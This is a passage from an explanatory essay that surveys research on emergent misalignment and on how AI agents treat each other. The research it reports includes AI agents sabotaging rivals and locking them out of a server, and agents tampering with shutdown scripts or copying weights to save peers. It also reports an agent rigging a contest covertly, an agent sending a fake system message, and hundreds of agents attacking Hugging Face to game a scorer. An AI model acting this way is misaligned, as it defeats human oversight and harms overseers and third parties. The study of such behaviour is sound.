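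Researchers could avoid this problem by naming who benefits, asking both models whether they would rather GPT-4o or Claude received the money, and checking whether each chose itself. Mazeika and colleagues did something similar with GPT-4o alone, comparing how it valued different amounts of wellbeing for named people and AIs. GPT-4o valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American, and the wellbeing of other AIs above that of some people. If these choices reflect what it wants, GPT-4o isn't indifferent to how other AIs fare, but we can't tell from its answers whether those AIs care about GPT-4o.

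## Whether models trained into misalignment go wrong in the same direction

Agreement between well-behaved assistants might not continue if their training fails, so it helps to compare models whose training has gone wrong, which researchers can produce on purpose. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code, and the model began to misbehave on questions unrelated to programming. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) recount in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* that it told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a quick way to get money and argued for wiping out humanity. Researchers use the term emergent misalignment for broadly harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples.

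How often the misalignment appeared depended on the questions. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that Betley and colleagues counted 20 percent of answers as misaligned on eight questions they had selected, but only 6 percent on 48 questions they had fixed in advance. They also fine-tuned a model on the same insecure code with requests that presented it as material for a security course. That model mostly kept behaving well, so the code alone can't explain the change, and the intention behind the code seems to have mattered.

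These experiments come closest to testing whether misaligned AIs' goals would agree. GPT-4o, for example, argued for human extinction without being asked to. Different narrow datasets can stand in for different developers' mistakes, and all the models learned from much the same human text in pretraining. If training failures lead to the same unintended goals, a model that learned to write insecure code and one that learned to give bad medical advice should have similar goals. But most of the studies fine-tune several copies of one model, so their results are probably more alike than results from rival developers' models would be.

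### A villain that many models share

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, showed that training on data other than insecure code can also make a model broadly misaligned. At OpenAI, they fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong answers in eight fields, including health, law, car maintenance and mathematics, and every dataset had this effect. For example, when asked for ways to make money quickly, the model trained on bad car advice suggested bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers also caused broad misalignment in a reasoning model. A reward score contains much less information than a written example, so Wang and colleagues suspected that training drew on something the model already had.

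To look for it, they used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity down into features, in this case 2.1 million, few of which are active at once. They compared the features' activity before and after the bad fine-tuning and found one that perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones. They named it the "toxic persona" because, in ordinary text, it responded most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it to the original GPT-4o's activity made the model misaligned, and subtracting it from the misaligned models made them behave better. Some reasoning models mentioned a character, such as a "bad boy persona", while working out their answers.

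Anna Soligo and colleagues reached a similar result the same month with a simpler method. They made one steering vector from a misaligned model's good and bad answers. Removing that vector's direction from models fine-tuned on other data made them behave better too.

Models trained into misalignment on different data may also rely on some of the same components. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) fine-tuned three copies of a small Qwen model, one each on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless advice about extreme sports. They ranked 368 attention heads, components that move information from one part of a text to another, by how far each shifted the model's activity in the direction associated with misaligned answers. Three heads ranked in the top five for all three copies. If the top fives had been picked at random, the chance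 of even one head appearing in all three would have been about 1 in 1,000. Replacing the output of each copy's top five heads with the original model's reduced misaligned answers from 51 to 13 percent in the financial copy and from 42 to 11 percent in the sports copy, but only from 39 to 23 percent in the medical copy.

### Whether the villain was there before the bad training

Nadaf looked for the shared direction in a Qwen model with 14 billion weights that had undergone no harmful fine-tuning. Nadaf gave the model the same answer twice, once after an instruction describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one describing the speaker as careful. Since the answer was identical, any difference in the model's activity while processing it came from the description of the speaker. Nadaf repeated this for four subjects and found a set of directions for each. The sets overlapped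 by 0.51 on average, where 1 is complete overlap and chance would give about 0.0008.

Nadaf then fine-tuned the model on bad advice while removing these directions from its activity, and it gave no misaligned answers. It gave them 27.7 percent of the time without the removal, and 27.5 percent of the time when Nadaf removed the same number of random directions instead. Adding the directions to the original model produced misaligned answers up to 45 percent of the time. Three versions that other researchers had fine-tuned on medical, financial and sports advice had changed in nearly the same direction as one another. The similarity between their changes was 0.90, compared with 0.11 expected for comparable random changes.

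Nadaf proposes that the model has learned a general representation of who is writing, because human authors' traits carry over from one subject to another. Someone who gives reckless medical advice is probably reckless about money too. A dataset of bad advice is therefore evidence about its author, and training on it changes the model's representation of the author on every subject. Mentioning a security course prevents this by giving an innocent reason for the bad code. If this is right, it supports part of the shared-data argument. Two developers could make entirely different mistakes and still bring out the same character in their models, because both models had learned it from human writing.

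Nadaf measured changes in internal activity, which may represent what kind of person is speaking without determining what that person wants. The figure of 0.90 may therefore differ from e, the similarity between two AIs' departures from human values. If e were 0.90, two AIs that each had a similarity of 0.5 with human values would have a similarity of more than 0.9 with each other.

Removing these directions from a model that was already misaligned eliminated only about 36 percent of the misalignment. Removing them during training stopped the model from learning to give bad advice even in the subject it was training on, so Nadaf can't tell whether the procedure removed misalignment or the ability to represent a bad character. All the measurements also come from one model, and its misalignment was weak when Nadaf trained it on code. Copies trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 2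 to 5 percent of the time, and copies trained on the security-course version did so 5 to 8 percent of the time, the reverse of Betley and colleagues' result.

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) offers a different explanation, that narrow fine-tuning wears away the model's safety training. In a well-behaved model, the direction involved in suppressing insecure code was closely related to the one involved in suppressing unsafe conversation, so damage to one could easily damage the other. On this account, misaligned models would resemble each other because they had all lost the same restraint. That wouldn't necessarily give them the same goals. Lost restraint also can't be the whole explanation, because Wang and colleagues got just as much misalignment from a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training to refuse harmful requests.

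### Different kinds of bad behaviour

Even models with the same toxic feature misbehaved in different ways. Wang and colleagues found that models trained on code more often mentioned a desire for control or violated people's privacy, while those trained on bad advice more often gave users harmful advice. Models trained on data with obvious errors also gave more satirical and absurd answers than those trained on subtle errors, and their sarcasm-related features were more active. Soligo and colleagues found separate directions for particular kinds of misalignment, in addition to the general direction.

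Domingues and colleagues measured this variety on a larger scale. They fine-tuned eight models on thirteen datasets and scored eight behaviours separately, including deception, discrimination, flattery and hostility to humans. They left out test questions on the subject of the training data. A score of 0 means that fine-tuning did not change the behaviour, and 1 means that the behaviour became as bad as possible. Among 1,317 pairs of fine-tuned models with exactly the same misalignment rate on Betley and colleagues' eight questions, 68 percent differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour, most often deception.

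The most misaligned models had more similar profiles, though this may be because they had less room to differ. The starting model also mattered a lot. Averaged over all datasets and behaviours, Ministral 3 14B scored 0.57 and Qwen3.8 27B only 0.001. Domingues and colleagues suspect that their fine-tuning method had little effect on Qwen because of its unusual architecture. They trained each combination only once, so some differences could be due to chance in training.

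Models that behave differently may still have the same goal, just as a burglar and a forger may both want money. But in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) found that misaligned models also differ in how they describe themselves. They fine-tuned a Qwen model on six datasets, showed each version descriptions of an aligned AI and a misaligned one, and asked which it resembled more. The versions trained on financial, medical and sports advice chose the misaligned AI at least 96 percent of the time. Those trained on insecure code, security advice and legal advice chose the aligned AI every time. Yet when these three versions answered each test question ten times, they gave at least one harmful answer to between 65 and 97 percent of the questions.

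The models also differed in how often they recognised their own harmful answers as typical. When shown one of its own harmful answers and an alternative, the financial model picked its own as the more typical 99 percent of the time, and the insecure-code model did so only 14 percent of the time. If AIs chose allies they thought were like themselves, these two could end up on different sides despite behaving similarly. Weckauff and colleagues' preliminary analysis suggests that the models all represent harmful behaviour in a similar way, and that each model represents its view of itself separately from that behaviour. If so, training could change one without changing the other.

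### Whether there is a stable character at all

Fine-tuning on bad data may damage a model's ability to keep up any character. Costa and Vicente (2026) call this persona-model collapse in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*. They had four models play each of 100 characters, such as a tour guide who specialises in Himalayan plants, and answer 30 moral questions ten times per character on a scale from 0 to 5. They then repeated the test with versions of the models fine-tuned on either insecure or secure code.

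Training on insecure code made GPT-4o's answers more extreme. The original model chose 0 or 5 for 19 percent of its answers, compared with 48 percent after training on secure code and 73 percent after training on insecure code. The answers also became less stable. In 109 of the 3,000 combinations of character and question, the insecure version's ten answers differed by at least four points, compared with two combinations for the secure version and none for the original. Training on secure code also caused a good deal of instability, so the bad content explains only part of the effect. The models did about as well as before on a general knowledge test, which suggests that they hadn't simply become less capable.

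Costa and Vicente also asked the original models to play toxic characters. Those characters gave low ratings to questions about care and fairness, whereas most of the insecure-code models, answering as themselves, rated nearly everything highly. This is evidence against the idea that the models simply switched from assistant to villain. Costa and Vicente think a model could shift towards a darker character and lose its distinct characters at the same time. Such a model may not have a lasting goal to compare with another's, and two of them might agree in one conversation and clash in the next.

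A goal should also survive small changes in training. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) concludes that emergent misalignment is more brittle than earlier work implied. A few good examples seemed to undo it almost immediately, and models then seemed to resist becoming misaligned again, but much of this depended on the length of the answers in the training data. When the researchers evened out the lengths, they could misalign and realign models repeatedly. They also found only limited evidence of a stable internal signature of misalignment. Nadaf replies that the uneven lengths were in the examples the study had made to realign its models, not in the datasets other researchers had used to cause misalignment, and that evening them out doesn't remove the misalignment itself.

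Wang and colleagues had already reversed most of the misalignment with little training. About 120 examples of secure code reduced GPT-4o's misalignment to 0.1 percent, and a similar amount of correct health advice reduced it to 0.5 percent. An agent with a firm final goal would have reason to resist such a change, but nothing suggests that these models tried. However, a fix may sometimes only hide the misalignment. After Nadaf edited a misaligned model's weights to remove the persona directions, a particular prompt raised its preference for misaligned answers again.

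### Models with opposite politics

None of the datasets so far gave models a reason to disagree with each other, but those in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* did. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) wrote 200 economics questions, each with a right-leaning and a left-leaning answer in dry academic prose. They fine-tuned one copy of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on the right-leaning answers and another on the left-leaning ones. The answers were factually defensible and didn't mention parties or politicians.

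The two models moved apart even on subjects unrelated to economics, such as criminal justice and the environment. Another model rated the political leaning of their answers from 0 to 1. On average, the right-leaning copy moved 0.19 to the right of the original and the left-leaning copy moved 0.17 to the left. Training GPT-4.1 to prefer country music also moved it to the right, and training it to prefer pop, indie and hip-hop moved it to the left. Graham and colleagues also mention an earlier experiment in which training on outdated classifications of birds changed a model's apparent identity. Training on a narrow dataset can therefore produce many personas other than a villainous one.

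This is the closest these studies come to finding opposed values. The researchers chose the economic disagreement, so we can't infer from the experiment how often separate developers' models would end up opposed. But some of their other datasets were closer to ordinary business use. Fifty examples of workplace advice, which tended to explain individual problems in terms of wider systems, moved GPT-4.1 to the left by 0.15. Sixty-two practical questions about business and finance, with right-leaning answers, moved it to the right by 0.14. So a firm that wanted only an HR assistant and another that wanted only a finance assistant could end up with models that disagreed about many other topics.

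The two economics models departed from the original model partly in opposite directions, but both also became more likely to give extreme answers. Graham and colleagues asked questions meant to draw out extreme views and scored the answers from 0, for no extreme content, to 1. The original model scored 0.09 on the right-wing questions and 0.11 on the left-wing ones. The right-leaning model scored 0.28 and 0.31, and the left-leaning model scored 0.17 and 0.37.

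Some of the opposition may be shallow. Graham and colleagues asked the models to choose between physical directions, such as left or right at a fork. The original model chose the right-hand, clockwise or starboard option 47 percent of the time, the right-leaning models about 54 percent and the left-leaning ones about 41 percent. If learning about taxes makes a model turn right more often, it is probably following an association between words. The political shifts were also much smaller in one of Google's Gemma models, at 0.04 to the right and 0.09 to the left. When the researchers mixed in an equal amount of ordinary assistant data, the right-leaning GPT-4.1 differed reliably from the original on only two of ten subjects, while the left-leaning one still differed on all ten.

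### Why similar villains could still be rivals

Similarity of character is weak evidence that two AIs' goals agree. A villain usually wants power for himself, so two crime bosses with the same temperament, methods and contempt for the law may be each other's worst enemies. If fine-tuning makes two models take on the same villainous character, each may want to be the one in charge, and their goals would then be opposed however closely their internal activity matched. Each might also be spiteful towards the other.

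The aims that misaligned models describe include several of this kind. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) lists what models fine-tuned on wrong trivia answers or insecure code said they would do if nobody controlled them. The trivia models' answers included world domination, self-preservation, creating chaos and complete anarchy. Suppose that two AIs really had these as final goals. By the fixed-resources test, adjusted as before for goals about supremacy, they would relate as follows:

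| One AI's goal | The other AI's goal | Relation |
|---|---|---|
| Self-preservation | Self-preservation | Indifferent, if each cares only about itself |
| World domination | World domination | Opposed, since at most one can succeed |
| Chaos | Chaos | In agreement, if neither minds who causes it |
| World domination | Complete anarchy | Opposed |

The same kind of bad training produced all these answers, so even two models trained the same way could have goals that agree, conflict or are indifferent to each other. One insecure-code model's stated goal was freedom from human oversight and enough access to reprogram itself and other AIs. Two AIs with that goal might both welcome an end to human control, but each would then want to reprogram the other.

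Hostility to people is the goal such models would most plausibly share. In Domingues and colleagues' tests, anti-human sentiment rose on average in seven of the eight models. If two AIs wanted humanity gone for its own sake, either one achieving it would satisfy both, though they might still want opposite things afterwards. If each wanted people out of the way only so that it could rule, they would have a reason to cooperate for a while but would share no final goal.

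These answers may also come more from imitating fiction than from any goal. When Wang and colleagues increased the toxic feature's activity, GPT-4o answered like a comically evil character, and people expect comic villains to talk about ruling the world. An answer about world domination doesn't show that the model would pursue it, or that it would object if another model achieved it first.

No published experiment seems to have tested whether two emergently misaligned models have goals that can't both be met. Weckauff and colleagues came closest by having each of their models rate how harmful the others' answers were. The models rated harmful answers as less harmful than they were and harmless answers as more harmful. They may have treated each other's bad behaviour as normal, but they could equally have judged harm poorly and given ratings near the middle of the scale. Either way, a model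 could rate another's advice as harmless without having the goal of helping it succeed.

A more direct test could use the forced choices that Mazeika and colleagues used to measure utilities. Researchers could fine-tune two models on different bad data and have each rank three options for who decides how the world is run: itself, the other model, or people. Two models that each wanted power for itself would both rank themselves first. Their second choices would be better evidence of whether they would side with each other or with people than the similarity of their internal activity.

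## How AI agents treat each other when their tasks clash or their partners are at risk

How an AI treats other AIs is more direct evidence of its goals than what it says it wants, since it can say it wants to rule the world and then do nothing about it. By late 2026 researchers had collected a fair amount of this evidence. They had given copies of one model tasks that couldn't all succeed, asked agents to shut down other agents, and studied an incident in which hundreds of agents helped each other to cheat.

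### Three agents and one backend

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which three copies of one Claude model fought over an application's backend. Each copy had its own virtual machine, and the backend, written in Python, ran on a fourth. The researchers told one agent to rewrite the backend in Go, another in Rust and the third in TypeScript. None of the agents knew at first that the others existed. The researchers watched them for four hours, and repeated the experiment 120 times with each of several Claude models.

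All the models soon assumed that the other agents were obstructing them on purpose. They began sabotaging each other's work while protecting their own, and their methods grew more aggressive. Agents locked rivals out of the server, ran programs that repeatedly stopped their rivals' programs, and disguised harmful code as another agent's work. One Mythos Preview agent reasoned that locking out the others might harm real colleagues, but that an endless fight would make the live service unusable.

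Each run ended in one of four ways: one agent won by force, usually by taking away the others' access; all but one agent gave up; all three agreed on a truce; or the four hours ran out with nothing settled. Claude Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98 percent of its runs, or about 118 out of 120. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or ran out of time.

In some Mythos runs that ended in a truce, one agent first locked out the others, then reversed this and negotiated. Agents that made peace often left written apologies, removed their harmful code, explained that their instructions conflicted and asked a human to step in. Anthropic concluded that greater ability didn't simply make models better at handling such conflicts, since the Mythos models could also take forceful action faster.

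In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents held a tournament to see which language produced the fastest application. The Rust agent looked for criteria that would seem neutral but favour Rust, and reminded itself not to be caught choosing them for that reason. When Rust won, the Go and TypeScript agents gave up the backend, against their original instructions.

Since the three agents ran on the same weights, a difference in their values can't explain the fight. Copies of a model often behave almost identically. In another of Anthropic's experiments, 18 of 30 agents independently gave the same name to a new branch of a software project. The backend agents presumably shared a disposition to complete "my task", but that phrase referred to a different task for each agent, much as "my own reward" would refer to a different reward.

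If each agent wanted that backend in its own language as an end in itself, their goals were opposed under the fixed-resources test. More computing power would not have resolved the conflict, because only one version could be official. If the three languages are equally likely to win, the correlation between any two agents' utilities is -0.5, the same as for the two kings when a third ruler might get Milan.

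The agents still had a reason to bargain, because a broken backend was no use to any of them. If fighting had a 40 percent chance of wrecking the backend and otherwise gave each of the three agents an equal chance of winning, each would have a 20 percent chance of success by fighting and a 33 percent chance in a fair tournament. Even a tournament that gave Rust a 50 percent chance and the others 25 percent each would be better for all three than fighting. This may be why a somewhat biased contest could end the conflict.

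The fight got worse because the agents were wrong about their rivals' motives, whereas Fearon's explanation of war includes uncertainty about a rival's strength and resolve. In many of the runs that ended well, the agents realised that the others had conflicting instructions and weren't hostile. Anthropic blames the worst behaviour, by Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, on a recurring failure to consider what the others were trying to do.

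Security experts interviewed for TechRadar's *Why are 'paranoid' Claude agents launching a turf war* stressed different causes. Seemant Sehgal thought conflict was foreseeable when autonomous systems were given competing objectives and the means to act on them. Jeremiah Fowler thought two agents could clash simply because neither understood the other's intent or authority. Both causes seem to have contributed. Correcting the agents' mistake about each other's motives could stop the sabotage, but they still had to decide which language to use.

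### Rivalry over limited resources

Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 describes a different kind of conflict, in which instances sharing a workspace competed for limited resources. If there had been enough for every instance, none would have had a reason to interfere with the others, whereas the backend agents would have disagreed about the language even with ample resources.

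Anthropic produced a similar rivalry by having agents submit jobs to a system with limited capacity. When they had no other way to coordinate, they flooded it with automatic requests, up to 30 per second. In one run, the system accepted only 117 jobs from 2.4 million requests. No agent needed the others to fail. Their similarity made matters worse because they all chose the same tactic, which then stopped working for everyone. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, agents that could talk to each other also settled on the same strategy and all betrayed each other at the same moment, which lowered their total reward.

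Similarity can also help competitors cooperate. Anthropic had between three and eight agents sell the same product, each with instructions to maximize its own profit. In the first round, one agent with access to a private channel pointed out that a price war would cut everybody's margin, and by the third round the agents had agreed on minimum prices. Without a direct channel, they still matched each other's prices to the penny by watching a public list. Although their assigned goals conflicted, the agents found an arrangement that was profitable for all of them at their customers' expense.

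How people divide tasks among agents can create or remove conflict. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues (2026) tested models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba on simulated everyday tasks, such as sharing a budget or placing a group food order. In all four environments, the group did worse when each user had a separate agent than when one agent served everyone. Some agents overrode other users' requests or made unsupported claims about other people.

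Naming a team leader and stating clear priorities improved results when agents shared a budget. Preventing agents from ordering food until they had read their messages rescued more failed orders than rerunning the task did. If the agents had wanted each other to fail, reading more messages would probably not have helped so much.

### Whether models care how other AIs fare

An agent might also help another when it has nothing to gain. *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo, 2026) defines welfare regard as a disposition to consider, for others' own sake, how one's actions could benefit or harm them. One form of it, wanting another agent's preferences to be satisfied, is the opposite of spite and would give an AI a negative λ in the bargaining model.

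They tested five models (Kimi K3, Grok 4.3, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) in seven settings, pairing each model with every model in the group, itself included. Four of the settings produced quite different rankings:

| Situation | Behaviour | Most often | Least often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managing an agent that has received hostile comments | Comforting it | Claude | Grok |
| Filling a queue for computing jobs that another agent also needs | Giving up places in the queue | Grok | Claude, Gemini and Kimi, close together |
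| Seeing messages from a peer struggling with a proof | Comforting or praising it | Kimi | Grok |
| Building an experiment that might harm a model's welfare | Voicing concern or adding protections | Claude | Gemini |

Across all settings, Claude showed apparent regard for other agents 38 percent of the time, and the other models did so between 27 and 32 percent of the time. But a model that comforted others wasn't necessarily willing to give anything up for them. Grok never comforted the struggling peer, yet it was the most willing to sacrifice its own jobs. Some agents that needed places in the queue tried to get them by deception. In one case, a Gemini agent sent Kimi a fake system message telling it to cancel its jobs. Agents that received such messages generally recognised the trick.

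Two of the five models, Claude and Gemini, showed more regard for models from their own family than for others. Claude showed regard for other Claude models 48 percent of the time and for the rest 36 percent of the time. Its preference appeared in five of the seven settings, but in one of those it did not appear again when the researchers repeated the test. Gemini's preference came mainly from two settings, managing an agent and seeing a struggling peer. Grok treated other Groks worse than it treated other models.

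Cassel and colleagues then changed the labels on Claude's partners. In a scenario about buying supplies, Claude gave resources to a GPT model labelled as Claude 51 percent of the time, but to a Claude model labelled as GPT only 15 percent of the time. The label clearly affected Claude's choices, while the partner's real identity had no reliable effect, even though the models behaved differently. So Claude was responding to the name rather than detecting similar values in its partner. An AI from another developer might get the same treatment by claiming to be Claude.

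Claude's preference could partly reflect trust, since a model might reasonably expect its own family to behave more predictably. But Claude didn't say it trusted some models more. It usually said that it made gifts to supposed Claude models to maximize efficiency, and that it refused others because it needed to focus on its own task. About 71 percent of 510 reviewed transcripts in which the partner was a Claude model didn't mention the partner's identity.

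Some results are what one would expect from real concern. When Claude had to choose between its own task and helping a peer, it kept working if the peer expressed moderate distress or none, but was very likely to help if the distress was severe. In another test, it could step in to stop one agent from abusing another, but doing so meant leaving other conversations unreviewed. It always stepped in when fewer than three conversations would go unreviewed, and did so less often as that number rose.

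Claude's regard for other agents also depended heavily on its instructions. It gave up computing capacity nearly every time when the researchers described it as a steward responsible for every agent's results, but almost never when they described it as responsible only for its own service. A final goal of helping other AIs should not depend on a job description, although a strong sense of duty might override it.

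Among 66 models that Claude might have to experiment on, it showed more concern for those with more weights (a rank correlation of 0.86). When asked to make a false promise to a very small model, Claude reasoned that lying to something that size wasn't a meaningful ethical issue. This is hard to reconcile with a general loyalty to other AIs simply because they are AIs.

Cassel and colleagues also review experiments by others, with mixed results. In a simulation of life with scarce resources, Claude models mostly shared, while GPT-4o attacked other agents in 83 percent of trials and Gemini 2.5 models did so in 50 percent. Another experiment found that models cooperated more with models they believed were similar to themselves. But in trust games from 2024, most models sent less money to AI partners than to human ones. Unlike the welfare-regard study, those games compared AIs directly with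 people, and the result does not support the idea that AIs prefer their own kind.

### Protecting a partner from shutdown

Researchers at the universities of Stuttgart and Oxford told agents to monitor another AI system and switch it off if necessary. The agents tried to prevent their partner's shutdown in 38.3 percent of cases, according to AOinform's *Искусственный интеллект выступил против отключения других ИИ-агентов* (2026), a Russian-language news article that cites the German newspaper *Bild*. They altered the shutdown scripts or deleted important files, and some discussed how to avoid setting off an alarm. One agent said shutting down its partner would be comparable to murder if the partner lost its memory or identity.

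Cassel and colleagues describe similar findings from *Peer-preservation in frontier models*, by Potter, Crispino and colleagues. All eight models in that study acted to protect another model from shutdown without being told to. They inflated its evaluations, tampered with the shutdown mechanism or copied its weights elsewhere.

If these agents valued their partners' survival for its own sake, they weren't indifferent to each other, as two purely self-preserving AIs would be. Each would prefer that the other keep running if its own resources were the same either way. A group of misaligned AIs with this preference would share a reason to resist human control, even if they wanted different things once they were free.

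The Stuttgart and Oxford researchers suggest that the agents were reproducing behaviour and arguments from their training data. Human writing contains many stories in which someone refuses to kill a companion, including quite a few in which the companion is a machine. An agent that knows such stories could act like a loyal friend without having a lasting wish to protect AIs. Acting this way could still be dangerous, since deleting a file does the same damage whatever the agent's reason.

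Agents resisted more often when the shutdown looked more final. This fits concern for the partner and role-play equally well, since a permanent death makes a stronger story than a temporary one. They also resisted more when more agents took part, perhaps because they were copying each other or had more partners to protect. A useful test would replace the system facing shutdown with an ordinary database holding equally valuable records. If the agents protected it just as often, they might only be reluctant to destroy information.

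### Agents that gave up their own task

The largest case of agents helping each other was an accident. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of agents on cybersecurity tasks and meant to keep them isolated. Some had received impossible tasks by mistake and, while looking for a way to cheat, found a way to leave messages for each other. About 1,200 agents eventually used this improvised message board, and some 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

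Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined records from the incident for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research. They found that the agents aimed to trick the program that scored their work and seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that program worked.

Agents with unrelated goals would have had good reason to cooperate here. Each was trying to pass its own test, and a general method of cheating, unlike steel, isn't used up when one agent uses it. The agents could therefore share their discoveries even if they were indifferent to each other's scores.

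Some agents took part in experiments that would probably end their own chances of passing, which is harder to explain. Some volunteered to disable the program they were supposed to break into, to see whether an easier version would load. If it didn't, they couldn't restore the original. Other agents recruited volunteers, looking for agents with little of their budget left and sometimes pressuring them heavily.

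The sacrifices may have been smaller than they seem. One recruiter argued that the agent it was addressing had nothing to lose, because it had already spoiled its own chance of a valid score, and that the result could save hundreds of others. Suppose an agent has a 2 percent chance of passing, and giving it up would raise the chances of 200 others by one percentage point each. The others would gain two expected passes in total, and the agent would lose 0.02. It should volunteer if it values another agent's pass at more than a hundredth of its own. An agent with no chance left has no reason to refuse, even if it is completely indifferent to the others.

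Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents joined the attack because they thought the research into cheating would be broadly useful and because they were generally inclined to help their "peers". The agents realised that they were acting unethically and outside their task. Of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack, more than 90 percent quickly joined in. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* notes that there is currently no evidence that any agent tried to report or stop the others.

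Or Rubin, a sociologist at Tel Aviv University, offers three hypotheses about the sacrifices described in i24NEWS's *AI agents are learning to work together* (2026). Training to be agreeable may have made the agents easy to persuade. They may have learned solidarity from human writing. Their developers may also have trained them in groups and rewarded the group's success. Rubin describes an agent that doubted whether the experiment was worth its remaining time until others talked it into going ahead. This supports the first hypothesis, but persuasion can't explain the agents that volunteered.

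Cassel and colleagues raise another possibility, that the agents thought of the whole group as "me", in which case an agent that ended its own run would be looking after itself. They also mention an argument that the sacrifices were individually rational because the agents were committing in advance. An agent might expect to do better in a group whose members all volunteer when asked, just as Parfit's hitchhiker does better by being someone who would pay for the ride later.

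These explanations imply different things about misaligned AIs. If the agents cared about others' success, their goals partly agreed. If they were only agreeable, a person might have talked them out of the attack as easily as another agent persuaded them to join it. If training in groups taught them to help teammates, the habit might not extend to another company's AI. OpenAI was running all the agents in the incident, though on more than one model, so the incident can't show whether they would have sacrificed as much for another company's agents.

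### Why assigned tasks are weak evidence about final goals

The backend agents opposed each other because researchers deliberately gave them conflicting instructions, so their opposition isn't evidence of how often separate training would produce opposed goals. The agents were also copies of one model, and they could work against each other without having different final goals, as two lawyers from the same firm can argue opposite sides of a mock trial without disagreeing about the law. If each agent had acquired its assigned language as a final goal within four hours, final goals would be far easier to change than either the random-goals or the shared-data argument assumes.

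The truces suggest that the agents didn't hold their assigned languages as final goals. Some gave up their language after losing a tournament, and others asked a human to decide. An agent that wanted as much Rust code as possible would have less reason to do either, unless refusing would leave it worse off. Mythos 5's 98 percent is therefore probably too hopeful as a forecast for AIs with opposed final goals. Such AIs also couldn't ask people to settle the conflict if both wanted people out of the way.

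The experiment may overstate how much AIs with unrelated goals would fight. A backend is hard to divide, but the paperclip maker and the staple maker could split a supply of steel in any proportion. They would also have more than the experiment's four hours and might know about each other from the start. If agents fight mostly because they misread each other, giving them a way to explain their instructions could prevent much of the damage.

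Acts of kindness towards other AIs are somewhat better evidence about a model's own dispositions, because nobody told Claude to comfort its subagent or told OpenAI's agents to help each other. But developers train models to be helpful, and a model may extend that habit to anyone who asks, including an AI whose goal it would oppose if it understood what the goal was.
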